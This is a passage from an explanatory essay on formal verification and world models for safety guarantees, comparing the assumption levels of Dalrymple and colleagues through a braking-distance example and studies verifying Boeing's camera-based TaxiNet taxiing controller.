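"*x* complies with the policy, and *K*(*x*) > *n*"

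Suppose it could prove, for some large *n*, that no program shorter than *n* bits prints a particular *x*. A short program could then search through all the proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the *x* in it. The program has to contain *n*, but writing *n* down takes only about log *n* bits, so the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits. Since it prints *x*, it contradicts the statement.

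The proof is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The theorem rules out proofs that a case is both compliant and above that complexity, and all the difficulty lies in proving the complexity. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that formal systems cannot prove that particular strings are very complex.

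The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose each string starts with 0 if the cart's brake is on and 1 if it is off, and the rule is that the brake must be on. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A verifier can prove compliance by reading the first digit, even if the rest of the string is a camera image full of random noise. The verifier cannot prove that the noise is random, but the rule does not require that.

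Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output for a checker to confirm. This is sensible and close to what Dalrymple wants from AI systems. But if Hasan's conclusion were true for every policy, some compliant outputs would have no proof that the checker could accept, so the remedy would fail for them too.

Alan Turing and Henry Rice showed that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do some particular thing. This limits verification, but engineers only need a proof for the program they plan to use, and they can reject any program that lacks one.

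### Designing a system to fit its proof

Engineers can also design a system so that a proof is easy to find. Barwise reported that proofs of correctness rarely needed much ingenuity in his experience, and that a program whose proof did need it was suspicious. The last line of the cart's program, which caps the speed command, is an extreme example of designing for an easy proof.

Engineers can also change the surroundings to make them easier to model. If a locked fence keeps people out of an aisle, the model of that aisle no longer has to describe how people move, only whether the fence is shut. Smith thought models worked best where the relevant objects and their relationships were regular and clearly defined, as in a warehouse inventory, and the fence brings the aisle a little closer to that condition.

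A dispute about DNA synthesisers shows how much such a redesign can change what a proof requires. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed machines that provably could not make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A supporter replied online that the plan was much simpler, because a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would make only those.

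The proof would then only have to show that the machine correctly compares a requested sequence with the list, which requires no knowledge of biology. The board could still approve a harmful sequence by mistake, and someone could still tamper with the machine. A researcher who needed a harmless sequence that was not on the list would have to wait for the board to approve it.

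## Whether accuracy, readability, cost and guarantee trade off

Engineers who move up the six levels of Dalrymple and colleagues might expect a stronger guarantee but lower accuracy or more effort. One way to test this is to apply every kind of model to the same problem.

### One stop under every kind of model

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, when an obstacle appears ahead. Its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by *b* metres per second every second. It covers 10 metres during the delay, so the distance it needs is

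*d* = 10 + 400/(2*b*)

Engineers can easily measure the speed and the delay, but *b* depends on the road. Rough values are 8 on a dry road, 4 on a wet one and 1 on ice, which give stopping distances of 35, 60 and 210 metres. As *b* approaches zero, the distance grows without limit.

The table applies each kind of model to this stop, with invented figures. The learned predictor forecasts 35 metres. To set its margin by conformal prediction, engineers rank its errors in 999 held-out stops and take the 990th smallest, here 3 metres. The level 2 model weights a dry road at 90 per cent, a wet one at 9 per cent and ice at 1 per cent.

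| Model | Claim | Premise | Cost | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: 1,000 clean test stops, each with 40 m of room | Fewer than about 3 stops in 1,000 need more than 40 m (95% confidence) | Future stops resemble the tests | 1,000 test stops | Rain or ice |
| Level 1: learned predictor with a margin | This stop takes at most 38 m (99% probability) | The new stop is exchangeable with the held-out ones | Training data and 999 more stops | A new road surface, or a policy that seeks out unusual stops |
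| Level 2: weighted theories | The stop takes at most 60 m (99% probability) | The weights are right | Data and computing power | Moving to a colder region |
| Level 3: audited range, *b* from 4 to 8 | The stop always takes at most 60 m | *b* is never below 4 | Experts' time, and 25 m of unneeded room on dry roads | Ice |
| Level 3: audited range, *b* from 1 to 8 | The stop always takes at most 210 m | *b* is never below 1 | Experts' time, and 175 m of unneeded room on dry roads | Brake failure |
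| Level 4: range of *b* proved from physics | The stop always takes at most the distance calculated for this road | The laws of physics, and data on the tyres and road | Proofs that nobody has yet | A patch of ice missing from the data |
| Level 5: no assumption about *b* | None; no finite distance is enough | None | The vehicle cannot drive | Nothing |

The learned predictor is the most accurate of these models on ordinary days. If its typical error is 1 metre, it is more accurate on a dry road than the first audited range, whose limit is 25 metres too long. But on ice the vehicle needs 172 metres more than the predictor's limit.

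The first audited range also fails on ice. A vehicle that relies on its 60 metres would hit the obstacle at about 17 metres per second, having hardly slowed down. But a technician can at least read the range's lower limit of 4 and ask whether it holds in winter.

Without an assumption about grip, even a kilometre of clear road is not enough, because the vehicle would hit the obstacle if *b* were below about 0.2.

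A level 4 model also has to include the icy case unless somebody has measured the road. It would improve on the audited range if the experts had the wrong friction figure for rubber on wet asphalt, but not if they had forgotten that the road could be icy.

More cautious assumptions also mean driving more slowly. If the vehicle's sensors detect obstacles 60 metres away, it can drive at 27 metres per second on the assumption that *b* is always 8. It can drive at 20 if *b* might be as low as 4, and at about 10 if *b* might be as low as 1.

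Engineers can avoid part of this trade-off by learning more. With a sensor that reliably detects ice, the vehicle could assume a *b* of at least 4 on clear roads and at least 1 on icy ones. This model would be sound on all three roads and slow the vehicle only when necessary. Accuracy and guarantee therefore conflict mainly when the engineers' knowledge is fixed. However, the sensor adds cost, and the proof now also depends on it.

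### Steering an aircraft by camera

The braking example has one uncertain number, but a camera image has thousands. Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. The aircraft's equations of motion are short, but nobody can write equations that describe every image the camera might take.

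Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a learned generator of pictures. They studied a much smaller network than Boeing's that does the same job, so their numbers are only roughly comparable with those from TaxiNet itself. Their method has four steps:

1. They took 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of runway, recorded the aircraft's position and heading for each, and shrank the pictures to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
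2. They trained the generator to produce such a picture from a position, a heading and two extra numbers. The extra numbers stand for whatever else varies, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view.
3. They joined the generator to the controller's network. The joined network turns four numbers into a steering angle, so the verifier can describe its inputs with four ranges instead of 128.
4. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering angle over every picture the generator could make, then listed every cell the aircraft might reach next.

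The aircraft provably stays within 10 metres of the centre line if it starts anywhere on the runway with a fairly small heading error. If that error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft also provably reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The verifier could not decide some cases in which the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outwards and probably has no time to turn.

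These are yes-or-no proofs with no time limit, but they cover only pictures that the generator can make. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest match the generator could produce to each training picture. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. Another generator left out large parts of the centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it would have applied to a runway with the wrong markings.

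This measure is good for choosing between generators, but it does not establish soundness. The generator is unlikely to reproduce any picture exactly, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even the training pictures. The measure also does not test conditions missing from the training data, such as other weather and times of day, which the researchers left for future work. The researchers had to use judgement in setting the model's limits too. After seeing their first results, they narrowed the range of the extra numbers because the generator produced odd pictures at the extremes.

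### Tighter proofs and better systems

Later researchers kept the learned generator and tried to make the proofs less conservative. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) had the verifier follow the aircraft through two steps at once, instead of rounding its position up to whole cells after every step. This reduced the region in which the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240.

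They also studied a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, with a network that chooses the braking force from camera pictures. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. In simulation, the car crashed from 3,463 of them. When the verifier took one step at a time, it could not prove any of the others safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary. Such a car moves much less than a cell in one step, which lasts a twentieth of a second, but the verifier has to round up, so the modelled car can creep forward one cell at every step until it crashes.

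Taking three steps at once proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. When Cai and colleagues then slowed the controller from 20 decisions a second to 5, the number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 4.4 per cent, but the undecided share of all cells fell from 38.7 per cent to 3.5 per cent. An engineer who picked the controller with fewer undecided cells would therefore get the one that crashes from more starting points.

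Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* and removed the extra numbers from the generator. They argue that these numbers have no physical meaning, so engineers have to give them wide ranges, and the verifier then has to cover many pictures that no camera would take. Their generator makes only one picture for each state. Its training gives most weight to the pixels that affect the controller's action and little to the background.

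On a simulated braking system and three standard control tasks, the new generator gave the verifier bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a generator that had extra numbers. It also matched the camera more closely. The bounds are narrower partly because the new generator cannot represent two different pictures from the same position, such as one road in sun and in rain.

The taxiing task remains a common test. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) models it while keeping some randomness. One challenge in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is to prove that the joined network of Katz and colleagues stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula. If the proof succeeds, engineers can use the formula and its margin in place of the network.

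### Counting the network's mistakes

Another way to model the camera is to ignore the pictures and record how often the network is wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for Boeing's TaxiNet with 11,108 pictures. They sorted positions into five bands and headings into three, then counted how often the network confused one band with another. These are the results for heading:

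| True heading | Network's estimate: left | Network's estimate: straight | Network's estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Anyone can use these figures to follow an accident by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The network judges the position correctly with a probability of 84.2 per cent but takes "straight" for "left" with a probability of 30.4 per cent. If both happen, the controller turns right. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. The network places it on the line with a probability of 33.9 per cent and reads its heading as left with a probability of 10.7 per cent. In that case the controller turns right again and exceeds the limit of 35 degrees. The probability of the whole sequence is

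0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.009

or about 1 in 110. A program called PRISM adds up all such sequences, and it took less than a tenth of a second for a journey of 30 steps. Like the calculation above, the model treats errors in position and heading as independent.

The group also tested a guard that rejects a picture if the network's internal values resemble those behind earlier mistakes. About 82 per cent of pictures passed, and among these the network's accuracy on heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each attempt is independent, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is 3 in 100 million. The real chance is probably higher, because fog that spoils one picture is likely to spoil the next nine.

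The counts are only estimates of the true error rates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final result. They could not get beyond four steps within two hours, even though they left out any mistake that never occurred in the data. In 398 pictures of an aircraft on the far left, the network never placed it to the right of the line, but by the 3/*N* bound it could still do so up to 0.75 per cent of the time. Including such mistakes made little difference in the one short case they could check.

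*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds the intervals into the model, so it returns sets of distributions, as in the formal definition of a world model. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets different error bounds for different states, because a network may be much more accurate from some positions than from others.

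Neither refinement helps if the pictures come from a misleading mixture of conditions, and the original analysis assumed that this mixture would stay fixed. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. The network's heading estimate was correct for 91 per cent of the bright pictures and 54 per cent of the dark ones. The paper calculates the highest probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90 per cent of the time.

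| Light in the first 20 steps | Light in the next 20 steps | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random | Mixed at random | 30.7% |

The mixed figure is ten times too high for a sunny morning and far too low for a dark evening. More pictures from the same mixture would not have revealed this, because somebody had to think of treating light as a separate variable.

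Watson and colleagues also proved a bound on the probability of an error for any order of bright and dark periods. For suitable starting positions, the probability of an error in *k* periods of 20 steps is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ, which is 77 per cent for four periods. They warn against taking the exact probabilities literally, because their model of the aircraft is coarse. The bound covers only the two kinds of light in the data, so it does not apply to other conditions such as snow.

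### Leaving the camera out

The third approach has no model of the camera or the network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues worked backwards from the errors they wanted to prevent to calculate which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, however wrong those estimates were.

The simplest version has three bands of position and three of heading. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and an estimate makes the controller turn right. The aircraft is now in the right-hand band and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the heading limit. The next estimate is therefore safe only if it leads to a left turn. A runtime monitor stops the system after any other estimate.

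Seven states are enough to record all the rules of this kind, and a program on an ordinary laptop found them in 0.08 seconds. With 101 bands of position, the monitor needed 301 states and the calculation took 82 seconds.

The resulting proof covers fog, a dirty lens and an attacker who feeds the camera false images. But the monitor has about an 8 per cent chance of stopping the aircraft within the first two estimates, given the error rates measured on Boeing's pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A better network leaves this guarantee unchanged but makes the system more useful.

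The analysis also helps before anyone installs a monitor, by identifying wrong estimates that do no harm because they lead to the same steering command as the right ones. The group's industrial partner is using these results to work out what to require of the network.

### What the ranking leaves out

The taxiing studies only partly fit the six levels. A learned generator is close to level 1, yet it supported yes-or-no proofs with no time limit. The error counts are much easier to read and check, but they gave only probabilities. The analysis without a camera model gave the strongest guarantee, as expected from the ranking, but for a system that might stop after two pictures.

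The strongest guarantee was also among the easiest to compute. The more informative analyses needed more computation, such as the confidence intervals, which took more than two hours. The main drawback of leaving out the camera comes later, when the aircraft stops unnecessarily.

Readability was of limited help. A reader can check every number in the table of heading errors, but the table doesn't show that the network performs poorly in the dark. The researchers' written assumption that the mixture of pictures stays fixed was a better clue to this weakness.

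The levels describe how people obtained a model and who has checked it, but not how much the model allows for, which determines whether it is sound. A braking model that fixes *b* at 8 would fail on the first wet day, even if experts had audited it. A learned predictor with an added margin of 200 metres would be safe on all three roads, though nobody could read it and it would be very slow to use. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention one trade-off in a footnote, which is that a more abstract model of the world can be easier to verify but may predict less accurately.

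Their paper is also inconsistent about the upper levels. It places hand-written models at "Level 4 or 5", although a level 5 approach has no world model. It suggests that a model written by an AI system might reach level 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit it, but under the paper's definitions even a fully audited model reaches only level 3.

Part of the confusion may arise because engineers can move an assumption from the model into the specification, as with the conditions on the cart's brakes. A proof that the vehicle stops within 60 metres belongs at level 3 if the audited model contains the limit on *b*, and at level 5 if the specification does. Both versions give the same information about the vehicle, and neither applies on ice. The level number alone is therefore a poor guide to a proof's worth, and a buyer would learn more from the claim and its premises.

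### Mixing levels in one system

Păsăreanu and colleagues give a logical rule that lets engineers use different levels for different parts of a system. Suppose the controller and the aircraft are safe whenever some assumption *A* holds, and the camera and its network always satisfy *A*. Then the whole system is safe. Engineers can prove the first premise with one kind of model and support the second with another.

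For the braking vehicle, the first statement might be that it stops in time if *b* is at least 4 and the camera detects the obstacle at least 60 metres away. This is a mathematical proof. The evidence for the rest is statistical. Suppose the camera detects obstacles too late in at most 1 per cent of stops, and *b* is below 4 in at most 0.1 per cent. The probability of a collision is then at most

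0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011

or 1.1 per cent, whether or not the two failures are independent. If physicists replaced the figure for grip with a perfect proof, the limit would fall only to 1 per cent. The camera would still determine most of it. The same is true of the kind of claim. Once one part of the argument rests on a statistical bound, the conclusion about the vehicle is statistical too, however rigorous the other parts are.

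This applies only to parts the proof depends on. The vehicle might choose its route with a neural network that nobody understands, and the limit of 1.1 per cent would stay the same as long as the figures for the camera and the grip held on every route. A second safeguard can also make up for a weak part. If a crash barrier would stop the vehicle before it reached the obstacle, either the brakes or the barrier would be enough. Ice that made the brakes ineffective would probably not affect the barrier.

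Strengthening one part of a world model often leaves the weak point in another. In the braking study by Cai and colleagues, a fixed formula converts braking force into deceleration, so even a perfect camera model would not cover an icy road. The taxiing proof without a camera model covers every possible image, but it assumes that each command moves the aircraft exactly as the model specifies. The monitor never observes the aircraft's true position and in effect infers it from the commands. If a gust of wind pushes the aircraft sideways, the monitor will keep approving estimates of a position the aircraft has left.
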